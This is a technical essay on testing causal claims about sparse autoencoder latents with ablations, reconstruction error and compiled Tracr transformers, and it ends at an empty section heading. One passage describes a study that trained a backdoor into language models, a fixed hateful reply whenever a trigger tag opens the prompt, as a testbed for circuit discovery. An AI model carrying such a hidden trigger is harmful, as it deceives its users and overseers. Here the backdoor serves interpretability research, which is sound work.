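# Testing causal claims about sparse autoencoder features on models with known mechanisms

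## Necessity and sufficiency tests on sparse autoencoder features, and why they need checking

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A person can often name a direction, such as "French text" or "plural subject", by looking at the inputs that activate it. Researchers frequently claim that such a direction causes something the model does, and they usually support the claim with two experiments. In a necessity test, they remove the direction and check whether the behaviour fails. In a sufficiency test, they supply the direction, neutralise everything else and check whether the behaviour appears.

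Both tests can mislead, and in an ordinary language model it is hard to tell when, because nobody knows the right answer. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) explains that researchers can't check learned features against the true ones, since they trained the autoencoder to find the true ones. Researchers can instead run the tests on a testbed, a model or dataset for which they already know at least part of the answer. Even there, a wrong verdict can have several causes. The autoencoder may never have learned the feature, the researcher may have matched the feature to the wrong part of the dictionary, or the match may be right and the causal test wrong. In all three cases, the researcher sees the same result, a feature that should matter but apparently doesn't.

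### The residual stream and the autoencoder

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and every layer then adds something to that vector. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

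$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. The attention heads mostly move information between token positions, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position. The running total $h_\ell$ is the residual stream. Because it is a plain sum, a researcher can subtract one contribution, let the later layers run on what is left, and see what happens to the output.

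Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. They also assume superposition, meaning that models store many more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat both assumptions as hypotheses that hold in some settings and fail in others. They list known counterexamples to linearity and point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

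An SAE tries to undo the superposition. Write $x$ for the activation at some chosen place in the model. The encoder computes a number for each of the dictionary's units, called latents, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions $v_i$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. Training minimises

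$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that only a few latents fire on any one token. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values. The objective doesn't depend on what the model does with $x$, so training favours latents that help reconstruct activations, whether or not they affect the model's output.

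The rebuilding is never perfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders with 64 latents for every dimension of the activation, and the leftover

$$\epsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

still held between 1 and 15% of the variance. That leftover, the reconstruction error, will matter a good deal below.

### Ways of taking something out

Ablating an activation means overwriting it with a value that lacks the information under study. Zero is the simplest replacement. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy when tracing how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They argued that zero is an arbitrary number and that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as if it were a constant. They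 therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts.

In every sentence of this task, one of the names occurs twice, so an average over the task's own sentences would still carry the information that a name repeats. They instead used a reference set of sentences with three unrelated names. The same problem can arise when testing latents. If a latent fires at about the same strength whenever a name repeats, its mean over the task's own prompts is close to its ordinary value. Mean ablation then changes almost nothing, and the latent looks unimportant however much the model depends on it.

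Resample ablation replaces activations with ones from a run on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means both push the model too far from activations it could really have. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also prefer resample ablation because, with a well-chosen pair of prompts, it removes one fact and leaves the rest. For example, patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the kind of question.

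The objection to setting activations to zero is weaker for SAE latents, since a latent is off on most tokens and zero is its normal value. But the objection still applies when two latents nearly always fire together, because zeroing only one produces a combination that later layers rarely or never received in training.

An interchange intervention is the same operation as resampling (Heimersheim and Nanda list the two names as synonyms), but people tend to use the term when they have a prediction to check. If we copy the landmark information from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt, a resample ablation counts any answer other than "Rome" as an effect. An interchange intervention checks for a specific answer. If the copied value encodes the landmark, the model should now answer "Paris", and "London" would count against the hypothesis. This test needs a theory of the mechanism precise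 enough to predict the new output, which is one reason models with known mechanisms are useful.

### The two tests written out

Let $S$ be the set of latents under test and $r_i$ the replacement value for latent $i$, whether zero, a mean or a value from another prompt. The necessity test runs the model on

$$x_{\setminus S} = x - \sum_{i\in S}\big(f_i(x)-r_i\big)v_i$$

and the sufficiency test runs it on

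$$x_{S} = b + \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,v_i + \sum_{i\notin S} r_i\,v_i + e$$

where $e$ stands for whatever the researcher decides to do about the reconstruction error. Let $m$ be an average measure of the behaviour, such as accuracy or the gap in score between the right answer and a wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for the intact model, $m(M\setminus S)$ for the model with $S$ removed, $m(S)$ for the model with only $S$ kept, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything neutralised. Then

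$$\mathrm{Nec}(S) = \frac{m(M)-m(M\setminus S)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{Suf}(S) = \frac{m(S)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A set that does all the work and has no substitutes scores 1 on both.

Published definitions vary. Barez and colleagues leave out the floor $m(\varnothing)$ and divide by the intact score alone. On a two-way choice, a model with everything neutralised still gets half the answers right, so under their definition a perfect set can't score above 0.5 on necessity and an empty set scores 0.5 on sufficiency.

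These tests also need a criterion for passing. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) set one that is about as strict as any in use. Their latents belong to a sparse adapter, a small add-on through which they taught language models a backdoor, a fixed hateful reply whenever a trigger tag opens the prompt. For necessity, they require that the backdoor fire on none of the test prompts when they zero the set of latents being tested. For sufficiency, they zero every other latent in the adapter and require that any loss, compared prompt by prompt with the intact model, stay within two standard errors of zero. Most tests on SAE latents are looser and report a drop. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine latents selected for their role in in-context learning cut accuracy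 on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar firing rates and strengths left it at 93.6% on average. This is good evidence that the set matters, but, as the paper notes, it does not show that each of the nine is necessary.

### What happens to the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error $e$ can reverse a test's conclusion. Suppose the behaviour depends only on the size of $x$ along a single direction, and that size is 10. The latents in $S$ supply 6, the other latents supply nothing, and the reconstruction error supplies the remaining 4 because the autoencoder captured only part of the feature. With everything removed, the size is 0.

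| Treatment of the error | Left after removing $S$ | Necessity | Left after keeping only $S$ | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept | 4 | 0.6 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Error removed | 0 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.6 |

Keeping the error inflates the sufficiency score, because the part that the autoencoder missed still contributes to the output. Discarding the error inflates the necessity score, because the resulting damage is attributed to the latents. If a researcher keeps the error everywhere, including in the floor, the floor rises from 0 to 4. The set then scores 1.0 on both tests, and neither score reflects the missing 40%.

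Makelov and colleagues chose the demanding combination. Their sufficiency test replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, so the error goes. Their necessity test replaces $x$ with its mean plus $(x-\hat{x})$, so the error stays and only the reconstruction disappears. In the example above that gives 0.6 both times, which is the honest figure for how much of the feature the dictionary holds. (They apply the tests to the whole dictionary at once, as a check that it captures the task at all.)

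Marks and colleagues instead treated the error as a separate component that an explanation may include or leave out. When they left out the residual stream errors, the model's performance dropped sharply, and no number of latents could restore it. Leaving out the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. But removing only a few latents wiped out performance on their grammatical task, even with every error term still in place. With the same model and autoencoders, latents can therefore look close to decisive in a necessity test but inadequate in a sufficiency test. Part of that gap comes from the autoencoders' errors and is weak evidence about the latents.

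### Where the tests come from

Researchers first developed these measures for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that carry out a task. Wang and colleagues explained the Mary-and-John task with a circuit of 26 attention heads and judged it by three criteria. Faithfulness means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model, completeness means that it contains all the parts the model uses for the task, and minimality means that it contains no unnecessary parts.

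*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets the first two side by side, with $\overline{C}$ for everything outside circuit $C$:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

When $C$ is a set of latents, faithfulness is the sufficiency score and one minus completeness is the necessity score. Completeness here is the score of what remains after the circuit is removed, so the ideal is 0, whereas Barez and colleagues use the same word for the share of a behaviour that an explanation covers, where higher is better.

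The original definition of completeness was also harder to meet. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restates it as a requirement that the circuit and the full model still agree after a researcher knocks out any subset of the circuit's components from both. There are too many subsets to test them all, and a small sample is unreliable, so later work mostly removed the whole circuit at once instead. That takes less computation, but it drops the part of the definition that would have exposed backup mechanisms.

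The scores are hard to interpret even for attention heads. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the intact model's margin, while a set of 189 heads alone did better than the whole model, giving a score above 1. This can happen because, as Wang and colleagues had already found, some heads push against the correct answer. An experiment that neutralises such heads along with everything else outside the circuit will improve the result.

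The results also depend on the type of ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get when replacement values came from other runs, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection, and that mean ablation gave much more complete ones. Barez and colleagues conclude that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and estimate that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of behaviour.

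### What changes when the unit is a latent

An attention head is part of the model, so any two researchers who ablate head 9 of layer 9 remove the same existing component. A latent is only a candidate feature learned by a second network, and it can be wrong in several ways before any causal question arises.

An ablation test can make a sparse autoencoder latent look necessary even when the latent corresponds to nothing the model uses. Removing the latent still subtracts a real vector from the residual stream, and that vector will usually overlap with some direction that later layers do use, so the behaviour may well get worse. The test can also miss a real feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's decoder direction can match a true feature exactly even though its encoder never fires when the feature is present. Zeroing that latent changes nothing,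 so the test result is "not necessary" even though the ablation left the feature in place.

A latent may also represent only part of a concept. Makelov and colleagues found that their autoencoders tended to split a two-valued property, such as which of two names comes first, into many latents with no clear meaning. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for autoencoders, describes a related fault called feature absorption. A latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the right tokens and miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents fire on those instead. Ablating one of these partial latents leaves the others working, so the necessity score is low. Karvonen and colleagues regard zeroing latents as a stronger test of whether a small group captures a concept than turning them up, because turning up a few may be enough to change what a model does, while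 turning the concept off requires finding all of them.

The split can differ between two trainings of the same autoencoder, so feature ablations need a check across seeds that head ablations do not. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests, on an image model, whether an ablation from one SAE has the same effect when repeated with the matching latent in an SAE trained from a different random seed. Because a feature captured by one latent in the first dictionary may be split across several in the second, the paper also scores two composite replacements, a sum of up to eight latents chosen one at a time and a weighted sum over the entire second dictionary.

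Ablating a latent can also mislead when feature directions overlap. Removing latent $i$ subtracts $f_i\,(v_i\cdot u)$ from the activation along any other direction $u$. If the latent fires at strength 10 and the two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.2, the activation along $u$ falls by 2. If the behaviour depends on $u$ and is close enough to a threshold, this drop makes it fail, and the test attributes the failure to latent $i$ instead of the feature along $u$.

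Finally, the autoencoder may have no latent for a property that matters to the task. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion. When two properties matter to the task and one has even a slightly larger magnitude, the autoencoder tends to learn only that one. Causal tests on the dictionary then can't find the other, except indirectly, through behaviour that depends on the reconstruction error.

### Either feature, or both

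The tests can go wrong for purely logical reasons even when the autoencoder is perfect, with one latent per feature, no overlap and no error. Suppose features A, B and C are all active on some prompt, and C plays no part in the behaviour Y.

| Set under test | Y = A or B: necessity | Y = A or B: sufficiency | Y = A and B: necessity | Y = A and B: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | fails (B covers for it) | passes | passes | fails (B is missing) |
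| B alone | fails (A covers for it) | passes | passes | fails (A is missing) |
| A and B together | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| C alone | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Suppose a behaviour depends on features A and B but not on C. If either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one of them never breaks it, so the necessity test gives A and B the same result as C. If both are needed, neither produces the behaviour alone, so the sufficiency test cannot distinguish them from C. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching between prompts. Writing corrupted values into a clean run, which is a necessity test, finds every input of an "and" but misses the inputs of an "or". Writing clean values into a corrupted run does the reverse.

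Running both tests distinguishes A from C in either case, since A passes one and C passes neither, but a feature that contributes to the behaviour can also fail both. Suppose the behaviour requires a further feature D, so that Y = (A or B) and D. Removing A has no effect because B and D still produce the behaviour, and keeping only A doesn't produce it because D is missing. A therefore fails both tests, as an idle feature would, although the pair A and D is sufficient and the pair A and B is necessary. Only tests on sets of latents reveal A's role, and 20 candidate latents already form more than a million sets.

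Passing a test can also be ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the "or" case with two internal nodes that each copy the input. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model's output perfectly, so faithfulness can't identify which one is the mechanism. If anything, preferring small circuits makes this worse, because it selects {A} or {B} and rejects the correct circuit, {A, B}. Comparing the effects of single-node interventions does distinguish them. Setting A to zero in the real model preserves the output because B still carries it, but doing the same in the circuit {A} eliminates the output.

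Chen and colleagues generalise the table. The smallest set that satisfies faithfulness contains every input to each "and" but only one input to each "or", and the reverse is true of the smallest set that satisfies completeness. They add a third kind of gate that sums its inputs, for which both tests give partial credit. In the language models they tested, "or" gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while "and" gates often joined different functions that the task needed together.

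Wang and colleagues had already found such a backup in GPT-2 small, where some heads copy the name to the output only after the usual name-copying heads are removed. Backups are normally partial, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they restore about 0.7 of the lost effect. A component with a necessity score of 0.3 may therefore produce the entire effect in an undisturbed run. Results can also change with the prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that an SAE feature that is necessary under the tested conditions may have a substitute under others.

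So a failed test is weak evidence that a feature is idle. Its strength depends on how often models use "or", "and" and combinations of the two, and no one can work that out by running the same tests on the same models.

### Calibrating a test

Medicine has a standard procedure for a test nobody has yet learned to trust. Researchers give it to people they already know to be ill and count how many it catches, then to people they know to be healthy and count the false alarms. Calibrating a necessity or sufficiency test works the same way. The researcher applies it to features that certainly drive the behaviour and records how often it passes them, then applies it to features that certainly don't and records how often it passes those. (Going from these two rates to the chance that a latent which passes is really causal takes one more number, the share of tested latents that are causal to begin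 with.)

The random controls in published work partly substitute for features known not to be causal, but they must be chosen carefully. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, have 425,984 latents in total, and only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them change at all between the two versions of a prompt. A control drawn from the full pool would consist mostly of latents that do nothing in either run, and any set would look impressive by comparison. The paper therefore draws its controls from latents that changed on at least one training example. Even a well-matched control is only probably idle, though, and there is no common substitute for features known to be causal. Averaging over random sets shows whether the chosen set is unusual, but not how many causal features the test would have missed.

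The mix of mechanisms in a testbed matters as much as the number of cases. The one-at-a-time necessity test would be right every time on a testbed made entirely of "and" mechanisms, and would miss every cause on one made entirely of "or" mechanisms. Either result would be correct for its own testbed but would not transfer to a different mix.

A testbed supplies an answer key that states which features matter and which do not. Answer keys vary greatly in how much we can determine from them.

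The strongest kind of known mechanism is one written directly into a network's weights. The compiler Tracr, for example, turns a short program into a transformer in which every variable has a known location and role. A researcher can then trace a failure to a latent that was missing, matched to the wrong variable, or misjudged. The drawback is that these networks are less realistic, because they were never trained.

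For the next kind of known mechanism, the designer chooses where or how a network should carry out a task, trains it under that constraint, and tests whether the constraint held. Masiak and colleagues did this inside real language models by letting the backdoor examples update only a designated block of latents in each adapter. They confirmed the location by ablating the block on fresh prompts, so the ground truth itself depends on an experiment. The training constraint determines which block must contain the backdoor, but not which latents in the block produce it. Some may even suppress the behaviour when left on their own, so the whole block can fail a sufficiency test that its subsets pass. Masiak and colleagues therefore grade a method by how much of the circuit it finds lies within the block.

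Ground truth is weaker still when it identifies the units but not their roles. Makelov and colleagues used labels on each prompt to compute a direction for every name and position in the Mary-and-John task, and showed that these supervised directions approximate and control the model's behaviour well. This makes them a good standard for judging an unsupervised dictionary. However, the account of what later layers do with each direction relies on a circuit that other researchers inferred from the same kind of experiment that is in question here. Synthetic activations with planted features also belong in this category when no downstream network computes anything from them, because the researcher knows every direction exactly but has no behaviour to disrupt.

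The weakest answer keys consist only of labels. RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one fact about a city and leave its other facts alone. Its labels record that Paris is in France and that people there speak French, but not where or how a model stores either fact. Several scores in SAEBench also compare latents with labelled concepts, such as a person's profession, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. Labels are easy to obtain and work on any model, including large ones that nobody could build by hand. But when an autoencoder scores badly against them, the latent may be missing, it may have been matched badly, or the test may be faulty.

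## Compiled transformers: writing the mechanism into the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that sets a transformer's weights from a program, without training, and labels every dimension of the residual stream with the variable it holds.

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. It contains only operations that a transformer can carry out. A RASP variable has one value for each position in the input. On the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An elementwise operation computes a new variable at each position separately, so 3 × `indices` is 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. To move information between positions, the program first builds a selector, a yes-or-no table over pairs of positions, and then averages a variable over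 the positions that the selector picks out. If each position selects itself and everything before it, the sequence 10, 20, 30 becomes 10, 15, 20.

Tracr compiles elementwise operations into MLPs, selectors into attention patterns, and the average into what a head writes to the residual stream. It first graphs which variables depend on which, then works out every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum length are fixed. Next it translates each operation into an MLP or a head from a hand-built library and assigns these to layers so that each runs only after its inputs exist. Every variable gets its own dimensions, orthogonal to all the others and reserved for it throughout the network. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension that applies, and a numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the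 number. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

A selector may pick out nothing, but an attention head has to attend somewhere, so Tracr puts a start marker at the front of every input as a fallback. Tracr also forbids joining two selectors with "and" or "or". Lindner and colleagues prove that, in their encoding, one attention pattern can't implement the "or" of two selectors except in very limited cases. They could still write programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper.

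### One program, variable by variable

Their running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, 12 for the input embeddings and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. It has two layers, but the first attention step and the last MLP do nothing. They are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLPs.

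| Variable | Writer | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, one dimension per token | Embedding | First MLP |
| `indices`, one dimension per position | Embedding | Second attention step, to choose where to attend |
| Start marker and a constant 1 | Embedding | Second attention step, as the fallback (MLPs can also use the constant) |
| `is_x` | First MLP | Second attention step, as the value to average |
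| `frac_prevs` | Second attention step | Output |

The selector `prevs` has no row because it exists only in the attention head's weights. An SAE trained on the residual stream cannot learn a latent for it, so an answer key for latents should leave it out.

### Both tests on paper

We can run the two tests by hand on the input "x a c x", intervening just after the first MLP. The necessity test sets a variable to zero at every position, and the sufficiency test sets everything else to zero. We measure behaviour as the share of the four outputs that are correct. With everything set to zero, the network outputs four 0s, all of them wrong, so the floor is 0.

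| Kept or removed | Output after removal | Necessity | Output when kept alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0 |
| `indices` | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| `is_x` and `indices` | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1 |
| `tokens`, the "x" dimension | unchanged | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| `tokens`, the "a" dimension | unchanged | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

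`is_x` is a cause and passes the necessity test, but it fails the sufficiency test because the head also needs positions. Without them, the head scores every position equally and averages over all five, including the start marker, which gives 2/5 everywhere. This is the "and" case again, and the pair `is_x` and `indices` passes both tests. The "a" dimension is idle and correctly fails both.

The "x" dimension of `tokens` has the same value as `is_x` at every position of every input. The first MLP computes `is_x` from it, and no later layer uses it. Zeroing it before that MLP breaks the output, but zeroing it just afterwards has no effect, so an answer key has to name the layer as well as the variable. Because the two variables always fire together after the MLP, only an intervention or the weights can show which of them affects the output from that point on.

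For calibration, an answer key that lists what changes the output is better than one that lists everything the weights read. The attention head reads the start marker, but only as a fallback for positions that select nothing, and in this program every position selects at least itself. Removing the marker alone therefore has a negligible effect on the output. A key based on what the weights read would still count the marker as used, so a necessity test that correctly found no effect would be scored as a miss.

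The program also predicts the exact result of an interchange intervention. If we copy `is_x` at the last position from a run on "x a c a" into the run on "x a c x", the last output should drop from 1/2 to 1/4 and the other three should stay the same.

### Why an autoencoder learns little from this

Before compression, a compiled model is a poor test for an SAE. Each variable sits on its own axis, so anyone can read it directly from the activations. Lindner and colleagues point this out and suggest rotating the axes. A rotation would defeat a method that inspects one neuron at a time, but it shouldn't make the test much harder for an SAE, which can learn directions at any angle. The variables would still be at right angles, so there would be no superposition to undo, and zeroing a latent that matched one variable would never disturb another. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) add in *InterpBench*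 that most weights and activations in these models are zero, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations.

Even so, an SAE might not recover the program's variables. The twin variables from the previous example are both 1 whenever the token is "x". Two latents, one for each variable, would each fire at strength 1 and give a total sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them would reconstruct the activation just as well by firing at √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training with the usual penalty and unit-length decoder directions therefore favours the merged latent, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each variable.

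Zeroing the merged latent breaks the output, as it should, because the latent contains `is_x`. But the matching rule can pair the latent equally well with `is_x` or with the "x" dimension of `tokens`. The necessity test agrees with the answer key under the first pairing, but the same correct result counts as a false alarm under the second.

### Compressing the residual stream

To get overlapping directions, Lindner and colleagues squeezed their compiled models into fewer dimensions. They took the original residual stream, of size $D$, and added a single matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is smaller than $D$. Whenever a layer writes to the residual stream, $W$ compresses what it writes, and whenever a layer reads, $W^\top$ expands the stream back to $D$ dimensions. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only $W$, to minimise

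$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),\hat f_W(x)\big)+\sum_{i}\big(h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the output of the compiled model, $h_i$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the compressed versions. The first term keeps the answers right. The second pushes every layer to compute what it did before, because if the compressed model found another way to the right answer, its mechanism would no longer be known.

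The fraction program shrank from 14 dimensions to about 6 with no loss in performance. At 8 dimensions, Lindner and colleagues found that $W$ kept mostly separate dimensions for the "x" dimension of `tokens`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and dropped the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need. The position variables overlapped, which fits earlier findings on superposition, since only one of them is active at a time. The twins also shared part of their space, and Lindner and colleagues attributed this to the similar information they carry. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions of greatest variance, did not separate needed from unneeded variables in this way.

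For anyone testing an SAE, the useful product is $W$ itself. If $a_j$ is the value of variable $j$ and $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W$, the compressed activation is

$$\tilde h = \sum_j a_j\, w_j$$

The rows are thus a complete list of reference features with known directions and known overlaps, each attached to a variable whose role the program fixes. A layer that reads variable $k$ receives

$$\tilde h\cdot w_k = a_k\lVert w_k\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq k}a_j\,(w_j\cdot w_k)$$

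and the sum on the right is interference from the other variables. Suppose the rows for the twins have a dot product of 0.3. After the first MLP, the "x" dimension is still idle in the program, but removing it now lowers what the attention head reads as `is_x` by 0.3, and the output falls. A researcher who knows $W$ can compute the overlap's share of that drop and subtract it. The rows that shrank to nearly nothing matter as well. An SAE with no latent for "a" has missed nothing, because the compressed model no longer represents "a".

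Compression can change how a model represents its variables, so the compiler's labels may no longer describe it correctly. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. They traced the gap to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled model stores it as a categorical variable, while the compressed one seems to store it as a number along a single dimension. An SAE that correctly found that direction would be marked wrong under the compiler's labels. Researchers should therefore compare the layers of each compressed model with the original before using the rows of $W$ as ground truth.

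A second problem is that compiled programs may not tolerate much superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compressed compiled models for reversing and sorting a sequence, using a variant with a ReLU after the projection to suppress small interference. They trained SAEs on the compressed models and estimated the number of effective features from how evenly the latents shared the total activation. The count settled at 12 for reversal, where the compiled model had used 45 dimensions, and at 10 for sorting. It never exceeded the number of available dimensions. With further compression, features disappeared and then the model stopped working.

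Their explanation is that superposition needs features that are usually off, while the variables of a sequence algorithm are active on nearly every input. This doesn't contradict the overlapping positions in the fraction program, since two directions can overlap even when there are fewer features than dimensions. Bereska and colleagues had hoped to use these models for controlled validation at different levels of superposition, but had to give that up. To study heavy overlap, researchers have to plant features in synthetic activations instead.

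Bereska and colleagues counted features but did not ablate any latents. A short search of preprints found no study that ran necessity or sufficiency tests on SAE latents in compressed compiled models and compared the results with the program, though a longer search might find one. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason, since a compression run took Lindner and colleagues between one and four hours on two processor cores, and the necessary tools have been public since 2023.

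### A perfect score on four compiled tasks

The published result that looks closest to such a calibration comes from O'Neill and Bui (2024), who try to find which attention heads belong to a circuit without ablating anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, they train a small SAE on the outputs of attention heads, using a few inputs that require the circuit (positives) and a few that don't (negatives). For each head and input, they record only the index of the latent that fires most strongly, as a code. A head probably belongs to the circuit if it produces many codes on positives that it never produces on negatives.

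They tested this on four compiled programs, which reversed a list, computed fractions, sorted, and sorted by frequency. They scored the query, key and value parts of each head separately rather than whole heads. The method reached an ROC AUC of 1.0 on all four programs, meaning that every part inside the circuit scored higher than every part outside it.

A compiled model performs only one task, so there is no input on which its circuit is off. O'Neill and Bui therefore made negatives by corrupting the activations directly. If a query, key or value matrix in the compiled weights was entirely zero, they added random noise to the corresponding activation. Otherwise, they set the activation to zero.

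This means that the correct answers were used to construct the negatives. A part with zero weights produces the same zero vector on every positive, so at most one of its codes can appear only in the positives. A part that contributes to the computation produces varying outputs across the positives and the zero vector on every negative. A researcher could probably have separated the two groups without an SAE by checking which parts ever had non-zero activations. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that good performance was to be expected on such a simple task. I think the score also provides no evidence about whether latents are causes, because the method ranks parts of attention heads and no one removed or added a latent.

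The missing "off" inputs would also limit a proper calibration. The two tests can run, because individual variables do switch off (`is_x` is 0 on most tokens), but nobody can check selectivity. In a language model, a latent may seem necessary for a task because removing it damages everything the model does, and researchers look for that by running the same ablation on other tasks. A single-task model has no other tasks to test. It also has no latents that represent something unrelated, which are the most likely false alarms in practice. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their benchmark because single-task models have too few features to show superposition.

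One way around this would be to compile two tasks into one program and use an input token to select which answer to output. The compiled network would still compute both answers every time and discard one. The discarded branch would still be useful, because it would supply features that are active and structured but irrelevant to the output. These features should fail a good necessity test.

### More programs

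Estimating error rates requires many cases, and writing RASP by hand is slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, assembled 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights, some by prompting language models and the rest by hand. Most programs have 3 to 10 RASP functions, but the longest has 43, and the largest networks have 2.7 million parameters. With five attempts per task, GPT-4-turbo wrote correct programs for 57 of 101 tasks, compared with a 96% pass rate for the same tasks in Python. That result is two years old, so it is weak evidence of what current models could produce.

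Even a compiled transformer needs testing, because Tracr doesn't always convert a program into an equivalent network. In their checking procedure, each program had to run without errors, match an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's own validator and compile to weights. The finished transformer then had to reproduce the same 1,000 outputs.

Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but advise against developing methods on it, because compiled weights are much sparser and simpler than trained ones, and a method tuned on them may end up exploiting that simplicity. They also argue that any method able to interpret trained transformers should be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on a compiled model would be decisive evidence against a method. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious and allow that a method might rely on properties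 that only real models have. I think this caution is justified for SAEs. An SAE is built for many sparse features in superposition, while a compiled model has few features, which are often active and barely overlap, so an SAE could fail there because of the testbed.

RASP is also limited in what it can express. Its selectors are all-or-nothing and its outputs are definite, whereas circuits in language models often slightly raise or lower a word's probability. But whoever writes the programs controls the mix of "and" and "or" mechanisms. Tracr bans "or" only in selectors, so an MLP can still combine two variables with "or".

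Known programs can also come from other sources. Thurnherr and Scheurer mention two projects that generated RASP programs in bulk by randomly recombining a few basic operations, but object that the results are hard to decipher and don't resemble realistic algorithms. These drawbacks matter less for calibration, which needs a correct dependency graph more than a readable program. Lindner and colleagues also cite a method for learning transformer programs instead of writing them, and a theoretical construction that can express any computation.

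Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to follow compiled circuits. This gives more ordinary-looking weights, but makes it less certain that the network implements the intended circuit. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied that training to 30 candidates from TracrBench in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, and only 8 passed their check on the result.

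## Transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit

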